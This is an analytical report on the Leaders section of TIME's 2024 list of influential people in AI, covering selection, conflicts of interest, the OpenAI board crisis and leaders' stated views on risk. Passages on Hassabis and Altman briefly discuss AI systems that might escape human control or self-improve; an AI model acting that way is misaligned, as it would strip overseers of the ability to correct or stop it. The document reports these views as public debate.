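# The Leaders section of TIME's 2024 list of influential people in AI

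## The 2024 list and its fifteen Leaders

The TIME100 AI is the American news magazine TIME's list of the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). It is an offshoot of the older TIME100, which covers every field and recognizes people for changing the world, for better or worse. Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, introduced the first AI edition on 7 September 2023 in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023). Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) quotes his description of it as a "map of the relationships and power centers" in the field. The second edition came out on 5 September 2024, and the series continues with TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published on 27 August 2026.

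The 2024 edition has four sections. The Leaders section lists 15 people, most of whom head companies that build AI models or supply the hardware for them.

### How TIME chose the names

In a letter to readers, Jacobs wrote that editors and correspondents led by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed had interviewed their sources and consulted people from the 2023 list to find "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders" (TIME, 2024). In its press release, TIME (2024) added that the staff had asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for nominations. TIME does not publish a scoring method, criteria for influence, weights or the number of nominations.

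Ninety-one of the 100 honorees had not been on the 2023 list, partly because the editors were looking for the "best new additions." Jacobs took the figure as a sign of how quickly the field was changing. Some of the turnover surely does reflect that, but nine tenths of the most influential people in any field are unlikely to lose their standing within twelve months. A person's absence in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of lost influence. The nine who returned were probably people the editors felt they could not leave out, and they include three of the Leaders: Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Demis Hassabis.

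Wu (2024), a reporter at the technology outlet BTW Media, writes that the list has 15 Leaders, 25 Innovators, 24 Thinkers and 36 Shapers. The names in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) confirm the first two figures. The list does not define these categories, and the distinctions between them are loose. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, is an Innovator, while Huang, who runs its rival Nvidia, is a Leader. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI are also Innovators.

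### Who the Leaders were

The table follows TIME's order and gives each person's post in September 2024. The country is where the organization has its headquarters, not the person's nationality.

| Honoree | Post | Organization | Field | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | CEO | Google | AI developer and cloud | United States |
| Satya Nadella | CEO | Microsoft | AI developer and cloud | United States |
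| Sasha Luccioni | Climate and AI lead | Hugging Face | Research | United States |
| Sam Altman | CEO | OpenAI | AI developer | United States |
| Jensen Huang | CEO | Nvidia | Chips | United States |
| Rohit Prasad | Senior vice president and head scientist, artificial general intelligence | Amazon | AI developer and cloud | United States |
| Cari Tuna | President | Open Philanthropy | Philanthropy | United States |
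| Zhuang Rongwen | Director | Cyberspace Administration of China | Government | China |
| Mark Zuckerberg | CEO | Meta | AI developer | United States |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO | Google DeepMind | AI developer | United Kingdom |
| C.C. Wei | Chairman and CEO | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) | Chips | Taiwan |
| Masayoshi Son | Founder, chairman and CEO | SoftBank Group | Investment | Japan |
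| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general | Advanced Technology Research Council, Abu Dhabi | Government | United Arab Emirates |
| Liang Rubo | CEO | ByteDance | AI developer | China |
| Wang Xiaochuan | Founder | Baichuan AI | AI developer | China |

Most of the titles are simple, but a few need a second source. C.C. Wei, for example, had only recently become chairman of TSMC. TIME's *C.C. Wei* (2024) lists him as chief executive since 2018 and chairman since June 2024. TSMC's *Board Structure* adds that the previous chairman, Mark Liu, retired after the shareholders' meeting of 4 June, and that the new board then elected Wei to both posts. Focus Taiwan's *C.C. Wei, Jensen Huang, Lisa Su among Time's 100 most influential* (2024) also calls him chairman and CEO.

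TIME's *Masayoshi Son* (2024) mentions "his leadership" of SoftBank but does not give his job title. The job title in the table comes from Fortune's *Masayoshi Son*.

TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024) and the Technology Innovation Institute's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai Named Among TIME’s 100 Most Influential AI Leaders* (2024) report that Al Bannai held a post at the research council, an arm of the Abu Dhabi government. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed named on global list of 100 most influential* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the UAE's president also made him adviser for strategic research and advanced technology affairs, with the rank of a minister.

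Prasad's title, which comes from TIME's press release, means that he ran a new AI team at Amazon and reported to its chief executive. According to TIME's *Liang Rubo* (2024), Liang had run ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, since 2021, when he took over from his co-founder Zhang Yiming. According to TIME's *Wang Xiaochuan* (2024), Wang founded Baichuan in April 2023, which makes it one of the youngest organizations in the table. This report's only source for Tuna's title is TIME.

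Eight of the fifteen Leaders ran AI developers (companies or institutes that train their own large AI models) or, in Prasad's case, a developer's AI team. The other seven are two chip executives (Huang and Wei), two government officials (Zhuang and Al Bannai), an investor (Son), a philanthropic funder (Tuna) and a researcher (Luccioni). Al Bannai could also be counted in the first group, bringing it to nine, because his council trains the Falcon models.

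Eight of the organizations are American, three are Chinese, and Britain, Taiwan, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have one each. The British one is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. Counting by ownership would make nine American and none British.

### The terms the profiles take for granted

According to TIME's profiles, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon shared the declared goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pillay (2024), in *Demis Hassabis*, defines AGI as an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Chow (2024), in *Rohit Prasad*, defines it more loosely as an AI as smart as a human. Pillay's definition is more demanding, since a system could match a clever person in most respects and still fail at ordinary tasks.

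*Compute* is the industry's word for the chips and data centers that developers need to train and run AI models. The table happens to contain the main links of the supply chain:

- Nvidia designs the chips. Perrigo (2024) explains that its graphics processing units, or GPUs, make many calculations at the same time, where the main processor of a standard computer makes them in sequence. Nvidia developed them to draw video-game graphics, and neural networks, the kind of algorithm behind most modern AI, turned out to need the same sort of processing.
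- TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Apple design. In 2024, as TIME's profile of Wei notes, no other company could make the ones that the most advanced AI systems use.
- Cloud companies fill data centers with these chips and rent out the capacity. TIME's *Satya Nadella* (2024) gives this as the reason why OpenAI needed Microsoft.

A third term, *open-weight*, describes a model whose weights anyone may download and run. Weights are the huge set of numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models and sells access. Zuckerberg published the weights of Meta's Llama models, and Al Bannai released Falcon for free. People often call such models open source, as TIME does, but the label is disputed. TIME reports in its profile of Zuckerberg that purists object to the restrictions in Llama's licenses. The difference matters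 for safety because a developer can cut off a customer who abuses a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

Two risks recur in arguments about advanced AI, and TIME's profile of Tuna mentions both, as AI "aiding terrorists or going rogue". The first is usually called *misuse*, which means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons. The second is *loss of control*, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

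### Startups and giants

Jacobs wrote that startup labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dominated AI in 2023. He saw in the 2024 list "the outsize influence of a small number of tech giants". The startups, he wrote, could not keep up their pace without the giants' money and compute. He contrasted Pichai, who was enthusiastic about bringing AI to Google's billions of users, with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who was alarmed that so much depended on a handful of companies.

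The table fits the claim. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia account for six of the 15 Leaders, and OpenAI is the only American startup represented that trains leading models. But Jacobs's staff picked the names, so the table isn't independent evidence for the claim.

The business facts in the profiles are better evidence. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began with a $1 billion investment in 2019 and grew into a deal worth more than $13 billion. In the summer of 2024, Amazon hired several leaders of the AI startup Adept and paid the company a fee to use some of its technology. The giants therefore controlled what the startups needed, but they did not yet have the best product. When TIME went to press, OpenAI's newest chatbot topped a public leaderboard, ahead of the giants' own models.

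### TIME's own interests

TIME does business with some of the people it ranks. Notes under TIME's *Sam Altman* (2024) and the Nadella profile disclose that OpenAI and TIME have "a licensing and technology agreement" that gives OpenAI access to the magazine's archives. Jacobs's letter mentions that media companies "like TIME" are forming partnerships with leading AI companies, but does not name OpenAI.

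The second tie is through TIME's owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, who is also chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce invests in AI startups, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and employs Luccioni, one of the Leaders. Booth (2024) discloses the stake under Luccioni's profile.

TIME also earns money from the list. The consulting company Cognizant and the computing provider Northern Data Group sponsored a dinner for honorees in San Francisco on 16 September 2024. Over the next three days, TIME ran talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Luccioni was among the speakers, and TIME made a special print edition of the list for the audience.

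The agreement with OpenAI does not appear to have softened the Altman profile. The profile covers the OpenAI board's charge that he had been dishonest, his private stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, the resignations of senior safety researchers and the dispute over restrictive agreements for departing staff. But TIME has published no selection method, so an outsider cannot tell whether a commercial tie ever helped a candidate.

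### The complaint about Elon Musk

In *No 'Time' for Musk*, published in the New York Post two days after the list came out, Herzlich (2024) complained that TIME had left out Elon Musk, who had launched the AI company xAI and its chatbot Grok the year before. Musk had been on the 2023 list, which the Daily Tribune printed in full. Herzlich contrasted his absence with the actor Scarlett Johansson's appearance on the cover, pointed to Benioff's ownership of TIME and quoted social-media users, one of whom alleged a "personal vendetta".

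TIME's spokesperson addressed only conflicts of interest, saying the list included a disclosure for every company mentioned that was backed by Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm. The article contains no explanation from TIME for leaving Musk out.

Herzlich offers no evidence of a vendetta beyond the posts. The editors' search for new names would partly explain why they left out someone from the 2023 list, but they made exceptions for Altman, Huang and Hassabis. The reason for the omission remains unknown. Herzlich's article also describes Salesforce as a major investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the note under the Altman profile mentions no Salesforce stake. Either TIME's disclosures were incomplete or Herzlich was wrong about OpenAI.

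Musk is on the 2026 list as the chief executive of SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI. TIME's *Elon Musk* (2026) discloses that Benioff is an investor in SpaceX.

### Whose view is it?

A TIME profile is a poor guide to its subject's views on risk unless the reader distinguishes between stated views, institutional policy and TIME's description. A *stated view* is something the honoree said or signed. Institutional policy is what a company or government does, and its head may not agree with all of it. TIME's description is a reporter's judgment.

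TIME (2024) writes in its profile of Tuna that Open Philanthropy's grants have drawn scrutiny for favoring extreme dangers over present harms such as bias. Tuna wrote in an email quoted there, "Today’s AI biases foreshadow tomorrow’s critical risks."

Booth's (2024) entry on Zhuang covers only policy. It describes the Chinese regulation of August 2023, which requires developers to get government approval before releasing a generative model to the public. Zhuang's agency enforces the regulation, but the entry does not quote him.

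Interviews need the same care. Perrigo (2024) asked Pichai whether it would be good if digital life outcompeted human life, a position that Google co-founder Larry Page had allegedly taken in an argument with Musk. Pichai said that he and the founders had not discussed it in this way, then added, "I can speak to how we are approaching it as Google". He declined to give his own view and went on to describe the company's position.

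Ten of the 15 profiles do not include the honoree's view on the risks of AI: those of Nadella, Huang, Prasad, Zhuang, Zuckerberg, Wei, Son, Al Bannai, Liang and Wang. Some of these are only a paragraph long, so the omission may only reflect a lack of space. It does not prove that the person is unconcerned. Evidence of an honoree's view can come only from their own speeches, interviews and signed statements, not from an employer's safety policy.

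## How the Leaders section changed after 2023

The first Leaders section was larger. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 24 entries under Leaders and 25 people, because the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic share an entry. Only Altman, Hassabis and Huang were Leaders again in 2024. (The version in the Daily Tribune omits Huang by mistake.)

| 2023 Leader | Post in September 2023 | Category in 2024 | Later Leaders sections |
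|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | CEO, Anthropic | Shaper | 2025, 2026 |
| Daniela Amodei | President, Anthropic | – | 2026 |
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | Leader | 2025, 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO, Google DeepMind | Leader | – |
| Robin Li | CEO, Baidu | – | – |
| Clément Delangue | CEO, Hugging Face | – | – |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | – | 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | – | 2025, 2026 |
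| Raquel Urtasun | CEO, Waabi | – | – |
| Alex Karp | CEO, Palantir | – | – |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor | – | – |
| Greg Brockman | President, OpenAI | – | 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor | – | – |
| Sandra Rivera | Head of data center and AI group, Intel | – | – |
| Aidan Gomez | CEO, Cohere | – | – |
| Daniel Gross | Investor | – | – |
| Kai-Fu Lee | CEO, Sinovation Ventures | – | – |
| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI | – | – |
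| Jaime Teevan | Chief scientist, Microsoft | – | – |
| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer, Microsoft | – | – |
| Jensen Huang | CEO, Nvidia | Leader | 2025 |
| Clara Shih | CEO, Salesforce AI | – | – |
| Alexandr Wang | CEO, Scale AI | – | 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | CEO, Inflection AI | Innovator | – |
| Marc Raibert | Head of the Boston Dynamics AI Institute | – | – |

A dash in the third column means that the person was not on the 2024 list. This follows from Jacobs's figure of 91 newcomers, which leaves nine places for people from the 2023 list. TIME's press release names six of them: Altman, Huang, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Suleyman and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who both worked at OpenAI in 2023, were Thinkers in both years. The ninth is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who was a Shaper in 2023 and whom the Chinese-language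 site Wenxuecity (2024) lists as a Shaper again in 2024. So of the 22 people who left the Leaders section, two changed category and 20 dropped off the list.

### New people, often from the same companies

No category of the 2023 list included the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. TIME instead picked people one level below them, such as Scott and Teevan at Microsoft. In 2024 Nadella replaced Scott and Teevan, Pichai joined Hassabis, and Zuckerberg and Prasad gave Meta and Amazon their first places in the Leaders section. At Hugging Face, by contrast, a researcher, Luccioni, replaced the chief executive, Delangue.

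The rosters fit Jacobs's claim that startups dominated in 2023 and giants in 2024. Ten of the 25 Leaders in 2023 came from AI startups, compared with three of 15 in 2024 (Altman, Luccioni and Wang Xiaochuan). But it is hard to believe that Nadella, whose company had backed OpenAI since 2019, became influential only after September 2023. Part of the shift is probably TIME adding people it had left out of the first list.

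The Leaders section included two government officials in 2024, up from none in 2023. Seven of the 15 Leaders in 2024 came from organizations based outside the United States, compared with six of 25 in 2023. Taiwan, Japan and the United Arab Emirates appeared for the first time. The number of women fell from six to two.

The number of investors among the Leaders fell from four to one, although TIME had also changed how it categorized investors. Wenxuecity lists the investor Nat Friedman as a Shaper in 2024, whereas TIME had listed Hoffman, Andreessen and Gross, who did much the same work, as Leaders in 2023. The Shapers category grew from 27 people to 36, while the Leaders shrank from 25 to 15.

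### Suleyman and Dario Amodei

In March 2024 Suleyman left Inflection AI, the startup he had co-founded, to run Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. TIME moved him from Leaders to Innovators. The change of category can hardly be a demotion, since he had gone from a startup to one of the richest companies in the world.

Amodei was still chief executive of Anthropic, but the file name of the portrait in TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024) labels him a Shaper, as does Wenxuecity. TIME gave no reason for the change. It may have been Anthropic's influence on other companies, which much of the profile describes. Anthropic was the first developer to commit to safety measures that match the risks of a new model before training it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. It was also the first to announce that it had given the British government's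 AI Safety Institute early access to a model for testing. This influence could also be described as leading the industry, and TIME made Amodei a Leader again in 2025.

### The crisis at OpenAI

Two months after the first list came out, OpenAI's board fired Altman. In his 2024 letter, Jacobs described the episode as one of the most dramatic recent events in business, so it is an obvious possible explanation for the change in the roster.

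A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that it was removing Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

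Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them, and Scott, its chief technology officer, promised to match their pay.

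More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat credible. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on 21 November, the fifth day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Brockman also returned.

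The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. They did not find that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused it. They also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board along with three new directors, one of whom, Fidji Simo, later became an OpenAI executive.

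In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever gave some of the details that the board had not. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

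The testimony supports the lawyers' finding that the dispute was about trust. It also makes the board's vague announcement look less like a pretext, because the directors had a long list of specific complaints. Much of the memo was second-hand, though, so it is unclear how many of those complaints were true.

### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. In June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent AI. By early September the company had raised $1 billion with a staff of ten, according to Wenxuecity.

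Later in May OpenAI set up a safety and security committee to review its practices. Altman, the chief executive, was initially a member, so he was helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee in September.

Brockman began a leave of absence in August 2024 and returned in November. Murati resigned on 25 September, 20 days after TIME named her an Innovator for her work as OpenAI's chief technology officer.

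### Does the crisis explain the new roster?

The crisis at OpenAI explains very little of how the Leaders section changed. Only two of the 25 people in the 2023 section worked at OpenAI. Altman, who was at the center of the crisis, kept his place. Brockman lost his, and his leave may have counted against him, but TIME also dropped Daniela Amodei and Ibrahim, who held comparable second-in-command posts at companies that had no such crisis. Among the newcomers, Nadella's part in the crisis must have helped him, but Pichai and Zuckerberg also joined the section and had no part in it.

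The crisis's effect is clearer elsewhere on the list, where it seems to have added people rather than removed them. Sutskever and Leike are two of the nine who returned. Toner was a new entry in the Thinkers section, and TIME's press release identifies her as a former member of OpenAI's board.

Job changes do no better as an explanation. Of the 22 who left the section, three had moved to a new post by September 2024:

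- Suleyman had gone to Microsoft.
- Rivera had left Intel's data center group to run Altera, Intel's programmable-chip business.
- Gross had co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever.

The others had kept their posts. Li still ran Baidu, Delangue ran Hugging Face, Karp ran Palantir and Gomez ran Cohere. Brockman was on leave but still president of OpenAI. TIME still considered at least some of these people important, since it booked Daniela Amodei, who was not on the 2024 list, to speak at its Dreamforce talks that same month.

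The remaining explanation is the editors' preference for new names, which fits the numbers well. Twelve of the 15 Leaders in 2024 (80 percent) were new to the list, compared with 79 of the 85 honorees in the other three categories (93 percent). Five of the 25 Leaders from 2023 returned in any category in 2024, compared with four of the other 75 honorees, so Leaders were about four times as likely to return. Because the Leaders section changed less than the rest of the list, its turnover needs no special explanation.

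### The lists of 2025 and 2026

If the crisis had caused the turnover, the section should have settled down afterwards. It did not.

| Year | People in the Leaders section | Also Leaders the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 3: Altman, Hassabis, Huang |
| 2025 | 24 | 5: Altman, Huang, Son, Wei, Zuckerberg |
| 2026 | 26 | 3: Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk |

Between 79 and 88 percent of the section has changed every year, but the aim has stayed the same. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, Jacobs (2026) again promises "the best new additions".

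Five of the 15 Leaders of 2024 were Leaders again in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*. The other ten were neither Leaders nor Innovators that year. Amodei, Musk and Alexandr Wang returned. Wang had left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence lab with Friedman. The new names included Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of Cognizant, which had sponsored TIME's dinner for honorees the year before. There is no evidence that the sponsorship led to his inclusion.

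Of the 15 people in the 2024 section, only Altman and Liang Rubo were in the August 2026 section. Altman, who shares an entry with Brockman and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, is the only person to have been in all four Leaders sections. Liang returned after missing the 2025 section. The 2026 section has more people from 2023 than from 2024: Altman, Brockman, Musk, both Amodeis and Ibrahim, who is now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer.

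At least six of the 15 are not on the 2026 list at all. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026) that Huang and Wei are off the list, and the 11 ethnic Chinese honorees it names do not include Zhuang or Wang Xiaochuan. Zuckerberg and Son are also absent, according to Вильтовский's *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (2026) on the Russian site Lifehacker. The remaining seven (Pichai, Nadella, Luccioni, Prasad, Tuna, Hassabis and Al Bannai) are neither Leaders nor Innovators on the 2026 list.

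Some of the returns reflect events. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, 凤凰网 reports, and Musk had taken SpaceX public. Brockman had returned from leave to a bigger job, in charge of OpenAI's revenue and product marketing. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026) reports that Jacobs called the field "explosive and divisive" and gave Musk's stock-market listing and Amodei's clash with the Pentagon as examples.

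The 2026 Leaders include the heads of the chip company Broadcom and of CoreWeave and Nscale, which rent out computing power. They also include Liang Mong Song, the co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, whom Jacobs singled out for racing to build data centers. Their inclusion contradicts Вильтовский's view that the absence of Huang and others means attention has shifted from suppliers of computing power to people who build applications.

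TIME appears to rotate the people it lists, often choosing someone else from the same company. Prasad represented Amazon in 2024, followed by Andy Jassy, the group's chief executive, in 2025 and Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, in 2026. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also joined the section in 2026. Huawei's place went from its founder, Ren Zhengfei, to a director, He Tingbo. Gomez represented Cohere in 2023, and its chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, represented it in 2026. These changes did not reflect comparable changes in the companies' importance.

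Huang is the clearest case. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) calls the omission of such industry titans inexplicable. Yet eight months earlier, TIME had made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year and put both Huang and Su on the cover, as Catalini reported in *Time names the architects of AI* (2025).

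## Heads of companies that build AI models: posts and views on risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Of the eight heads of AI developers in the 2024 Leaders section, only Altman and Hassabis signed it.

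Nadella and Pichai did not sign, although senior people under them did, including Kevin Scott at Microsoft and James Manyika at Google. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, and signers could keep building the technology as fast as before. But people signed in their own names, so a signature is better evidence of a personal view than any company's safety policy.

### Sam Altman

In September 2024 Altman decided what OpenAI would build and when to release it. He answered to a nonprofit board and depended on Microsoft for computing power. According to TIME, he held no equity in OpenAI and drew a small salary, but had large private stakes in many of its collaborators and customers. He was also seeking up to $7 trillion from investors for a new chip manufacturer.

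Sam Altman gave his most detailed statement on risk to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

In a Washington Post article of July 2024, according to TIME's summary, he argued that democracies had to improve their cybersecurity, invest more in AI hardware and work with China on global norms if they were to succeed against authoritarianism. In 2023 he had talked mostly about what the technology might do, a worry that is a reason to slow down. Now he was talking about who would control it, which is a reason to hurry, though a person can hold both worries.

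The main criticism came from Jan Leike, who accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then set up its safety committee.

Altman's other defenses were weaker. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said Altman had disclosed all his investments to the board. Disclosure lets directors manage a conflict of interest but does not remove it. On the restrictive exit agreements, Altman said he had not known of a clause that could stop former employees from selling their equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature, though he may not have read them closely.

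Altman's view of regulation has changed. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that by September 2026 Altman welcomed a federal safety framework. A framework need not include licenses, so he has not necessarily returned to his 2023 position.

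Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in September 2026, and he spoke about risk more starkly than he had two years before. Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, presents an interview with him at a time when leading figures in AI were warning that AI would behave more ominously within weeks or months. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes him on "two ways AI progress could go very badly". Revell identifies them as losing control of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and concentrating too much power.

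Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Leike had accused him of abandoning this priority. It may soon be harder to keep, because OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, and public shareholders would be another group with an interest in speed. Shontell (2026) discussed the timing of the sale with Altman in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

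### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, which built Google's Gemini models. The lab was called DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. Pillay wrongly writes that it had been known as Google DeepMind since Google bought it in 2014. The date matters because the merger changed Hassabis's job from running one of two research groups to being responsible for the models on which Google's products depended. He told Pillay that DeepMind's work could now go into YouTube, Chrome and Android.

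He has called for caution since before ChatGPT's release. In November 2022 he told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who did not realize their material was dangerous. In 2024, as Pillay reports, he told an audience at the payments company Stripe that AI would do more good than any earlier invention, but "only if we apply it in the right way" and take the same care in building it. He did not say in that remark what the right way is.

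Hassabis was more specific in an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), where he named two main worries. One was misuse, because the systems that help scientists find cures could help someone else find toxins, so developers have to keep them from bad actors without denying them to everyone else. The other was loss of control as systems become more autonomous and begin to improve themselves. Altman also named loss of control as one of two risks in 2026, but his other risk was concentration of power rather than misuse.

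Perrigo asked whether AI systems would try to escape human control by default or only in unlikely cases. Hassabis said nobody knew. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagreed on the question, which he took as a sign that the risk could not yet be quantified. He said control might turn out to be easier than the pessimists feared, but he still thought the risk was significant and wanted researchers to measure it and deal with it in advance.

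Hassabis put AGI perhaps five to ten years away, later than Altman or Dario Amodei did. Part of the gap comes from how they define AGI. Hassabis required it to have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and suggested testing whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. Solving a conjecture would not be enough, because a scientist also has to think of conjectures worth solving. He suggested that others had watered down the term, sometimes to raise money.

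The most serious criticism of Hassabis concerns military use of DeepMind's technology. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or weapons. By 2024 Google was selling cloud services that included DeepMind's AI to armed forces. That May, nearly 200 of the lab's employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it had ruled out, including weapons.

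Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so", he said. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values were no longer certain to win, and that his lab had a moral duty to help in fields where it was best, such as cyber defense and biosecurity. He added that capable open models were now available to everyone anyway.

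These are reasons for changing a policy, but Hassabis also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles". That is true of the general rule that benefits must substantially outweigh harms, but the specific ban was gone. His examples are also easy to defend, since few of the employees who signed the letter would have objected to biosecurity.

Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2024 for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. In February 2026, still head of Google DeepMind, he told the BBC at an AI summit in Delhi that research on AI's threats was urgent, and he named the same two threats as before.

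### Sundar Pichai

Pichai, who has run Google since 2015, was Hassabis's superior. He could put a model in front of billions of people by adding it to Search, as Google did in the spring of 2024 with AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above the usual links. Within days, the summaries included advice to put glue on pizza.

In his interview in TIME's *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai explained that Google's ranking system first selects web pages and the model then summarizes them instead of answering from memory. This was meant to avoid hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Pichai put the hallucination rate at "let's say, one in 10 million" but gave no source. In May Google had published a similar figure, one in seven million, but that was the rate of answers that broke its content policies, not of wrong answers. Pichai did not mention that the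 model can still give a bad answer by summarizing an unreliable page, as it did with the glue advice, which came from an old joke on the forum Reddit.

TIME also pressed Pichai about writers and artists whose work Google uses to train AI without paying them. He called their argument important and said Google had given them a clear way to opt out. But the opt-out did not cover AI features in Search. Publishers could stay out of those only by losing visibility in ordinary search results, which was not a realistic option for many news sites.

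When the interviewer raised the possibility of digital life outcompeting human life, Pichai did not address catastrophe and talked about cancer detection and Google's wish to empower people. He had been more direct in April 2023, when he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI could do great harm if people deployed it wrongly, and that the speed of its development kept him awake at night.

He finally gave a view on the largest risks in June 2025, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave no number. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he was optimistic because people would unite against the danger as it grew. His optimism is justified only if the danger becomes obvious while there is still time to act. Two months earlier, Hassabis, who reported to him, had told Perrigo that dealing with the risks of such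 powerful technologies after the fact could be extremely risky.

Pichai has become more cautious about AI's everyday errors. He was still Google's chief executive in November 2025, when he told the BBC that people should not blindly trust what AI tells them.

### Satya Nadella

Nadella controlled the software through which most office workers would first use AI, as well as Microsoft's cloud and the computing power that OpenAI needed. He was also reducing Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. TIME reports that the company invested $16 million in Mistral and hired a team of leading researchers to build its own large language models.

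Nadella's public remarks on risk in this period were mostly about responsibility and security. At Davos in January 2024, he said the world would no longer put up with technology companies that had not thought through safety, equity and trust. In a memo to all staff on 3 May 2024, after a US government review condemned Microsoft's security culture, he told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

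Seventeen days later Microsoft announced Recall, an AI feature that regularly took screenshots of a user's activity so the user could search them later. Security researchers found that an early version stored this record in a database that malicious software could easily read. In June Microsoft made Recall optional and postponed it. The company did what the memo required only after outsiders found a flaw that its own staff should have caught.

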